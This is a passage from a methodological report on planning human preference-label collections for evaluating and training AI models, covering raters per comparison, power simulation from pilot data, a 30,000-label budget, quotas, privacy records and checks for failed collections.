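| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

On every dataset, at least one metric needed 1,000 labels or fewer, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had K above 10. The high values of K come mainly from total variation and KL divergence. For accuracy, the best K was 1 or 2 on four of the five datasets.

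The choice of metric matters a lot. For example, suppose 70% of people prefer response A, and one AI judge picks A 70% of the time while a second picks it 60% of the time.

| Measure | First judge | Second judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one vote and one verdict | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| Accuracy, hundreds of votes and verdicts | 100% | 100% | None |
| Total variation, one vote and one verdict | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
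| Total variation, hundreds of votes and verdicts | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With hundreds of votes, A is the most common answer from people and from both judges, so accuracy no longer distinguishes the judges. Total variation distinguishes them better because it compares 70% and 60% directly.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, likewise explain that extra items help more when testing whether a model matches the majority, while extra raters help more when testing whether it captures the range of opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found a similar split for numerical ratings. Extra raters helped more when the metric was average error, and extra items helped more when it was a count of wins, since a small change in two scores seldom changes which is better. Extra items also help more when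 measuring an average preference win rate, which agrees with the results of Riley and colleagues.

Very high values of K need more caution. With 1,000 labels and K = 140, a test covers only seven items, and with 250 labels and K = 240 it covers one. Such a small test can work in the simulator because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. But one real model may be better at coding and the other at poems, and then a single item could favour either, so the simulations probably understate the value of extra items.

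The advantage of a high K also depends on the size of the difference between the models. In a simulation that used the toxicity data, 2,500 labels and less noise, total variation ranked model A ahead 86% of the time with one rater per comment (K = 1), 77% with K = 10 and 87% with K = 250.

In all five datasets, raters put comments, conversations or tweets into categories such as toxic or safe, rather than choosing between two responses. Two of the datasets are separate questions about the same tweets. Pandita and colleagues haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data. Their general point should still apply to preferences, because a team can't check a predicted 70–30 split on a particular comparison with one or two votes. But the best values of K for a preference test could be quite different.

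### Keeping track of the same raters

The simulator treats every vote as coming from a new person. The follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resamples real votes and compares two ways of choosing raters. The first draws new raters for each item. The second keeps raters grouped as they were in the original data. On DICES, where all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, the second method draws one group and uses it for every conversation. On the toxicity data, where the same people judged all 20 comments in a batch, it draws a group for each batch.

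The table shows the smallest adequate budget, with the best K in brackets. Mean absolute error here measures how far a model's answers are from people's, much as total variation does.

| Dataset and metric | New raters for each item | Same raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
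| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |

For mean absolute error, keeping the same raters raised the best K from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. These values are approximate because, above K = 10, the study tested only multiples of 20 up to 100. With a smaller difference between the models, the best K rose only from 80 to 100 on DICES and from 8 to 10 on the toxicity data, though the required budgets rose in both cases.

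The DICES result may also reflect the total number of raters more than the number of raters per item. When the same K people judge every conversation, the only way to add people is to raise K. A test with 1,000 labels and K = 100 therefore covers only ten conversations. A preference test could instead give each of those 100 raters ten comparisons that no one else judges, which would cover 1,000 comparisons. The study didn't test that design, but it would be much better for estimating a win rate, because m is the same and N is far larger.

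*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares speech systems in Indian languages, also suggests that the total number of raters matters. Rankings became stable with about 100 raters for seven systems and 200 for five. With 200 raters, adding sentences beyond a certain point narrowed the margins of error but did little to make the ranking more stable.

The follow-up also weakens the rule that accuracy needs few raters. With new raters for each item, the best K for accuracy was 1 on the toxicity data, 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, compared with 1, 1 and 2 in the earlier simulator. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but a team with a large test budget should simulate its own case.

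### What a stable ranking hides

A win rate can stay the same while many of the verdicts behind it change. Suppose a second group of raters reverses 92 of 1,000 verdicts. If 46 reversals favour each model, the win rate doesn't change. If 60 favour one model and 32 the other, it moves by 2.8 points.

*Whose Gold?* looked for both effects in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. On 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two pairs chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Six models ranked in the same order whether the experts' or the crowdworkers' labels were used.

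Chance alone could explain the 9.2%. If experts and crowdworkers had identical views and every comparison split 82–18, two unanimous pairs of raters would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts apply different standards. Whatever the cause, anyone using the verdicts has the same practical problem, because two raters can agree on one winner and the next two can agree on the other.

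The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. When switching from one group to the other, the standard deviation of the change was about 1.9 points for a model's win rate and about 2.6 points for the gap between two models. The closest two models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When the study resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time.

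Rankings of more models are less stable because neighbouring models are closer together. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps would be 86%, and with 20 models it would be almost 100%. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, which is hard to confirm with only six models. A swap between two models 2 points apart may also matter little to anyone choosing between them.

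Disagreement about single comparisons matters more when a team uses the test set to check an AI judge. In *Whose Gold?*, three AI judges each agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. A judge's score can therefore depend on whom the team hired.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. The test requires at least three human labels per item. It replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much agreement changes. With three labels, the judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough, so a team could run the test with about 300 human labels. With the default prompt, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 trials across 20 datasets.

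Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when Krippendorff's alpha among human raters is at least 0.2. The judgements of persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* had an alpha of 0.118, so they would not qualify. A judge can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority group, so a team that cares about a particular group needs to test the judge separately on that group's labels.

### Simulating a test from pilot data

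Before paying for a test, a team can simulate votes that resemble its pilot data and check how often each design leads to the right conclusion. The steps below do this for a win rate.

1. Choose the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as a win rate of 54% instead of 50%, and how often the test must detect it.
2. Run a pilot that compares the two models, or earlier versions of them, and code each label as 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The covariance between different raters' labels on the same comparison estimates σ_P². The covariance between one rater's labels on different comparisons estimates σ_R². The rest of the variance is σ_e².
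3. Pick values of N, K and m. Draw a random effect for each comparison and each rater, using the variances from the pilot. Add both effects to 54% and limit the result to between 0% and 100%. This is the chance that the rater chooses model A on that comparison, so use it to draw a vote.
4. Analyse the artificial votes exactly as planned for the real ones, with a margin of error that accounts for repeated raters and comparisons. Record whether the test detects the difference.
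5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The share of successes is the design's power.
6. Set the true win rate to 50% and run the simulation again. The test should now report a difference only about 5% of the time.
7. Try other values of N, K and m, work out what each design would cost, and choose the cheapest one with enough power.

Korn and Welty's simulator is open source, but it compares models with human answers. For tests where people rate the models' outputs, Homan and colleagues suggest dropping the human answers and simulating the ratings instead, as step 3 does with preferences.

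The table shows roughly what to expect from 2,400 labels when the true win rate is 54%. It applies the variance formula to the illustrative values, which should give nearly the same power as a full simulation. The last column shows the typical error in the vote share for a single comparison when opinion is evenly split.

| Raters per comparison (K) | Comparisons (N) | Power with 60 raters | Power with 240 raters | Error for one comparison, in percentage points |
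|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 49% | 85% | 50 |
| 3 | 800 | 45% | 77% | 29 |
| 12 | 200 | 34% | 51% | 14 |

Hiring more raters improves the estimate of the win rate far more than lowering K from 3 to 1 does, but only a higher K improves the estimate of how opinion splits on particular comparisons. A team that wants both estimates can put most of its labels on separate comparisons and reserve some for a shared block, a smaller set of comparisons that many raters judge.

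The simulation's accuracy depends on the pilot's estimates. If a pilot with 30 raters who give 20 labels each estimates σ_R² at 0.02, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.036. Over that range, the power of the best design in the table falls from 96% to 72%. The team should therefore repeat the simulation with a high and a low value, and choose a design that still has enough power at the high one.

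Resampling the pilot votes instead of estimating variances can give a wrong estimate of how much extra raters help. If the pilot has six votes per comparison, resampling treats those six people as the whole population, so a simulated test with K = 20 would just reuse their votes.

If the test is meant to rank several models, the team can count how often the simulation recovers the right order. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this for 24 systems, with 30 choices from each participant. It estimated an 87% chance of success with 60 participants and 92% with 80, and set 80 as the minimum for its human test.

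No simulation of this kind will reveal a bias that all the raters share, such as a habit of picking the longer response. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives a similar example, an AI judge that favours a response because of its position. To look for a length bias, the team can check whether the win rate stays about the same when the two responses are of similar length.

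## Drawing up the full collection plan, with a worked budget

A team can split its budget between two designs, collecting one label on most comparisons to cover many prompts, and many labels on a small share to see how opinion divides. Community Alignment, the dataset Meta's researchers present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, combines the two designs on a large scale. It holds 233,319 choices by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each choice was between four responses, in a conversation of two to four turns.

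Raters wrote most of the prompts themselves, which spreads the data over things people actually ask. Other conversations opened with a prompt the researchers had prepared, and on 2,582 of these openings at least ten people chose between the same four responses. That makes at least 25,820 shared labels, or 11% of the total. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) says that users started from a prepared prompt only about 2% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with that count. The overlap stops after the first turn, because each rater then continues with their own prompt.

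The researchers compare their dataset with two earlier ones. HH is Anthropic's collection of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median choices per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Links labels to raters | No | Yes | Yes |

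HH's greatest weakness is how few people supplied its labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes about 30 "select" workers who regularly received the high-priority tasks, and according to the Community Alignment researchers, 28 people supplied most of the labels. With the illustrative rater variance of 0.02, a win rate from 28 raters has a standard error of at least 2.7 percentage points, no matter how many labels they give.

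PRISM has many more raters but no prompts shared between them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants talk to 21 language models on topics of their own choosing and score each response on a slider, recorded as 1 to 100. The scores rank all the responses, whereas Community Alignment records only the best of four. But the topics people raised varied somewhat with who they were. If older participants gave cautious answers higher scores, they might value caution more, or they might have asked about riskier subjects. Telling these explanations apart requires prompts that both older and younger participants judge.

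Community Alignment's advance is having ten or more raters on thousands of prompts, in several languages, with many labels from each person. Miranda had announced MultiPref, with four raters per comparison, in October 2024, about six months before Community Alignment's first labels. The Community Alignment paper is therefore wrong to call its dataset the first preference dataset, apart from a safety dataset it sets aside, in which several raters judge the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had also already asked three to five people to judge each comparison and explain their choice, so the paper's conclusion is wrong that no earlier dataset combined overlapping raters with written explanations.

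### Giving raters something to disagree about

Raters can only express preferences about differences that appear in the responses. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four responses are secular, the labels will show which secular reply raters like best, but not whether any of them would have preferred one that draws on faith.

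To find out how common this problem is, the Community Alignment team surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people chose one of four responses, most of which the researchers had selected to express different values. The researchers described these values with two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression, which stresses individual autonomy. People in every country were spread widely over both scales. The English responses of 21 language models nearly all fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

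Sampling more responses from the same model is an inefficient remedy. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values on an average of 15% of prompts. If the chance were the same for every prompt, each response would have about a 4% chance of expressing them, and reaching 60% would take more than 20 responses. The researchers reached 60% with four by asking the model to write them together and represent diverse values. Coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

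They then tested whether varied responses help a model learn. They compared three sets of candidate responses to the PRISM prompts: independent samples from one model, the original responses from 21 models, and varied responses from one model. An AI judge based on GPT-4o picked the response closer to a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows how often the same judge preferred a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning and DPO to the original model.

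| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, varied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The paper summarises the gain from fine-tuning as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. This summary fits 17 of its 24 results with varied responses. Most of the rest concern secular-rational values, where the models could shift less because they already leaned that way.

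This experiment used no human preferences. It used one judge for both training and scoring, so it fairly tests whether a model can learn a known preference from the responses, but not whether real users would like the result. It also covers only two scales of values, and the researchers say the evidence for their remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Even so, the comparison with 21 models is persuasive. A team that wants to learn about differences in values should vary the responses before it pays for more raters.

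Varied responses can distort other results. Shirali and colleagues showed that the ranking a model learns from pooled labels can depend on which alternatives the team included. A team also has to calculate the win rate between two models from their ordinary responses. Community Alignment kept one ordinary response among the four in each opening turn. A team should also record how it generated every response.

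### A budget of 30,000 labels

The precision of the following illustrative plan depends on assumed variance components, which the team should replace with estimates from a pilot. The team hires 600 raters, who give 50 labels each. At the earlier prices of $20 per recruit and $1 per label, this costs $42,000.

| Part of the plan | Labels | Labels from each rater | What it estimates | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
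| 24,000 comparisons with one rater each | 24,000 | 40 | A win rate | ±1.3 points |
| 500 shared comparisons with ten raters each | 5,000 | 8 or 9 | How often different raters disagree, on average | ±1.4 points |
| Repeats of shared comparisons by the same raters | 1,000 | 1 or 2 | How often raters contradict themselves, on average | ±2.2 points |

The first part supplies most of the training data. If its comparisons pair the responses of two models, the variance of the win rate is 0.05/24,000 + 0.02/600 + 0.18/24,000 = 0.0000429, and the standard error is 0.66 percentage points. Differences between raters account for 78% of that variance, so putting all 30,000 labels on separate comparisons would lower the standard error only to 0.64 points. Hiring 1,000 raters for 30 labels each would lower it to 0.54 points and cost an extra $8,000.

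The shared block and the repeats do almost no harm to the win rate, but they reduce the number of distinct training comparisons from 30,000 to 24,500. Nobody has measured how much a cut of that size hurts a reward model.

Each comparison in the shared block has ten raters, which makes 45 pairs. With the illustrative variance between comparisons, different raters would disagree 40% of the time on average, and the block would estimate that average to within 1.4 percentage points. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed only about 27% of the time, so a team should use its own figure. Ten raters are enough to describe types of prompt, but not to classify each prompt. If they split 5–5 on a comparison, the 95% interval for the population's share is 24–76%. An 8–2 vote gives 49–94%, which doesn't quite rule out an even split, so it takes at least 9–1 to establish a winner.

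Two of the ten raters on each shared comparison label it a second time. If they contradict themselves 15% of the time, persistent disagreement (τ) is 0.5, as in the pilot example, but now with a margin of about ±0.05. For a type of prompt with 100 shared comparisons, the margin would be ±0.12. Saravanan and colleagues also intend their method to be used this way, with single labels as the main source and repeats on a small subset. One or two repeats per person are too few to show whether a particular rater is reliable, so the team shouldn't dismiss anyone because of them.

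The shared block works best as a test set, kept out of training. If its labels were added to the training data individually, each shared comparison would count ten times as much as the others. The test set can be used to check whether the reward model predicts the winner and whether its probabilities match the votes.

### Changing the split for each goal

The plan above suits a team that hasn't settled on a goal. A team that knows it wants to train one policy, measure the spread of opinion or model each person's preferences can move labels between the plan's three parts without changing the number of raters.

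| Goal | Comparisons with one rater | Shared block | Repeats | Standard error of win rate | Typical error in one shared vote | Margin for average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 24,000 | 500 × 10 raters | 1,000 | 0.66 points | 16 points | ±0.05 |
| One policy for everyone | 28,500 | 100 × 10 raters | 500 | 0.64 points | 16 points | ±0.1 |
| Spread of opinion | 9,000 | 800 × 25 raters | 1,000 | 0.77 points | 10 points | ±0.05 |
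| Each person's preference | 22,200 | 50 × 120 raters | 1,800 | 0.66 points | 5 points | ±0.1 |

For a single policy, the small block tests the assumption that one policy is enough. If τ is high on some type of prompt, the team learns that its policy will disappoint a lasting minority on those prompts.

A team that studies the spread of opinion gives up most of its coverage of prompts. This can be justified when the team cares about a specific set of questions, such as 800 disputed requests that need a policy. If it wants to know how opinion splits across all the prompts its users write, 25 raters on each of 800 prompts may be worse than ten on each of 2,000, which costs the same.

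For individual preferences, each rater judges 37 comparisons that no one else judges and ten from the shared block, and repeats three. The team sets aside ten of the 47 first-time labels to test the model's predictions and uses the other 37 to fit that person's weights. Those 37 are slightly more than the 30 or so at which accuracy levelled off in the synthetic experiment by Barreto and colleagues. The shared block is small and dense, so any two raters have two comparisons in common on average, whereas most pairs have none in the undecided plan. This overlap helps the team count the distinct tastes among its raters.

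### Assigning comparisons to raters

With the 24,500 comparisons ready, the team can assign them as follows.

1. Draw the 500 shared comparisons at random from the whole set, so that they represent the rest.
2. Give each shared comparison to ten raters chosen at random, with eight or nine for each rater and a new mix of people every time.
3. Deal out the other comparisons at random, 40 to each rater, and show the two responses in random order.
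4. Split the work into two sessions several days apart. Put all the shared comparisons in the first, scattered among the others without any label.
5. Put the repeats in the second session, with the order of the responses swapped.

Some raters won't come back. In PRISM, 1,396 of the 1,500 people who filled in the opening survey went on to have conversations. If the shared comparisons are all in the first session, a 7% loss of raters after it removes some repeats and single labels but none of the shared comparisons. A much longer gap between sessions would lose more people and pick up real changes of mind. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored images again after six months, and the weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. We can't tell how much of the change was noise and how much was a change in taste.

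The new mix of people in step 2 links the raters to one another. Each rater shares a comparison with about 70 of the other 599, and is linked to nearly everyone else through one of those 70. If the team instead formed 60 closed groups of ten, each with its own shared comparisons, it would have just as many votes per comparison. But if one group chose model A unusually often, the team couldn't tell from the votes whether the people or the comparisons were unusual.

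Random assignment matters just as much when several companies supply the raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one vendor for general, science and coding prompts and another for prompts in languages other than English. The first vendor's raters tended to call a response "better" or "much better", while the second's more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. We can't tell which from their data, because the vendors had no prompts in common. Giving both vendors the same few hundred comparisons would have settled the question, provided that both had people who could read them.

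Response position causes a similar ambiguity. *Whose Gold?* reports that raters in MultiPref chose response B 1.78 times as often as response A. Raters may favour that position, or stronger models may have supplied more of the B responses. If the team randomises the order and records it, it can rule out the second explanation.

Raters can write some of the prompts, as in Community Alignment. If each rater wrote the prompts for 20 of their 40 single comparisons, the team would still have 12,000 comparisons on randomly assigned prompts, enough for a standard error of 0.72 points. The team should compare groups of people only on the assigned prompts, for the reason PRISM illustrates.

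### Quotas for small groups

A random sample of 600 people would include about 30 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. With the illustrative values, the team could estimate that group's win rate with a standard error of 2.9 points. Recruiting 100 of the 600 raters from the group would reduce this to 1.6. For results about the whole population, the team would then have to give each member of the group a weight of 0.3 and everyone else 1.14. This weighting reduces the precision of those results to that of an unweighted sample of 546 raters.

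The shared block needs its own quota for the group. If the team fills the ten places at random from an ordinary sample, 60% of shared comparisons will have no rater from the group. Reserving two of the ten places on each comparison for group members gives 1,000 labels that the team can set against other people's labels on the same comparisons.

Quotas can be hard to fill. The Community Alignment team gave its vendor target distributions, but 69% of the raters in India were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the labelling tool. Raters also had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor could check them, which probably made it harder to recruit people with less education. The researchers ran a second round aimed at the missing groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 raters (61% of the total) balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They couldn't balance it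 by education. A team with a fixed budget should recruit the hardest-to-reach groups first, before labels from easier groups use up the budget.

Kirk and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in advance. They ran separate studies for 33 countries, each with its own limit, so that countries with many active workers couldn't fill the places meant for others.

### What answers to allow

*HelpSteer2-Preference* let raters reject both responses as invalid but not call a tie, because the researchers wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice. In support, they report that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined verdict still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases.

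Their way of combining votes weakens that evidence. They collected three to five votes on each comparison, kept the three most similar, and rounded the average. If raters with no real preference each picked one response at random as "slightly better", three votes would produce a winner 25% of the time, and five votes would always produce one, because at least three of the five must match.

A tie option can waste labels. If a quarter of the answers were ties, for example, a team that left ties out of training would lose 6,000 of its 24,000 single labels. To avoid this loss, the team can ask raters who answer "equally good" which response they would pick if they had to, and keep both answers.

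The extra question takes time, so a team might ask it only in the shared block. Relatively few answers are enough to measure how often people have no preference. In the guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove, the number of answers needed is one sixteenth of the number of repeated pairs needed to measure persistent disagreement.

### Records and privacy

For every label, the team should store:

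- a rater ID that stays the same across sessions but isn't a name, email address or vendor account number
- an ID for the comparison, who wrote the prompt, which model wrote each response and with what instructions
- the position of each response, the answer, any reason given, and any comparison that the rater skipped
- the date, the time taken, the vendor and the version of the instructions
- whether the label was single, shared, a repeat or an attention check, and the chance that the comparison had of being selected.

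The plan should include storing the votes before any cleaning. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar votes per comparison and dropped comparisons where those three still differed widely, and to 0.878 after they dropped comparisons with no overall winner. The researchers treat this as a sign of reliable data, but a filter that removes disagreement raises agreement whether or not the removed votes were mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses the same filter, and NVIDIA's public release has individual preferences from at most three raters per comparison. The release therefore lacks the most divergent votes, which anyone studying disagreement would need.

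*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges dataset makers to release each rater's labels, partly so that others can study ties. It notes that an update to HelpSteer2 added the individual ratings, which was possible because they had been saved.

Detailed records make raters easier to identify. Community Alignment reports age in four bands, education in five and political leaning in seven, for five countries. Counting only two genders, that makes 1,400 combinations, more than twice the number of raters in the illustrative plan, so many raters would be the only person with their combination. What raters write can reveal more, especially when a stable ID links all of a rater's conversations. The instructions for Community Alignment told people to leave out names and addresses but invited them to talk about their work, religion or family.

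A team can reduce the risk by storing the list linking IDs to real people separately, and deleting it once it has paid everyone and finished the repeats. It can also publish broad categories instead of exact ones, and check free text for personal details before release. Labels on prompts the team wrote reveal much less about a rater than the rater's own conversations do, so the team could publish the shared block with rater IDs and restrict access to the rest. The team should explain all this to raters before they agree to take part. PRISM's participants gave informed consent, and an ethics board approved the study.

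### Signs that a collection has gone wrong

The team can run most of these checks after the first few thousand labels, while it can still change the plan.

| Failure | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are too alike | Many "equally good" answers, and raters contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict one another | Generate more varied responses |
| Raters remember their first answers | Few contradictions after a short gap and more after a longer one | Lengthen the gap |
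| Several people share an ID, or the IDs are scrambled | τ is near 0 although ties are rare, and the labels under one ID show no common taste | Check accounts with the vendor |
| Raters aren't reading | Wrong answers on comparisons with one relevant response, and very short times | Retrain or replace those raters |
| Raters favour a position | One side wins well over half the time although the order is random | Keep the order random and look for the raters responsible |
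| A few people do most of the work | The average number of labels per rater, weighted towards busy raters, is far above 50 | Cap the labels per rater |
| The shared block doesn't represent the rest | Its win rate differs from that of the single comparisons by more than about 2.4 points | Draw a new block at random |
| Groups write different kinds of prompt | Groups differ on their own prompts but agree on shared ones | Compare groups only on shared prompts |
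| Vendors train raters differently | On the same comparisons, one vendor's raters say "much better" far more often | Give all raters the same training |
| Raters avoid hard comparisons | Skips cluster on long or technical prompts | Recruit people who know the subject |
| The people who return are unusual | Raters who missed the second session chose differently in the first | Send reminders, and report τ only for those who returned |
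| Cleaning removes real disagreement | Agreement jumps after filtering, and close votes disappear | Go back to the raw votes |
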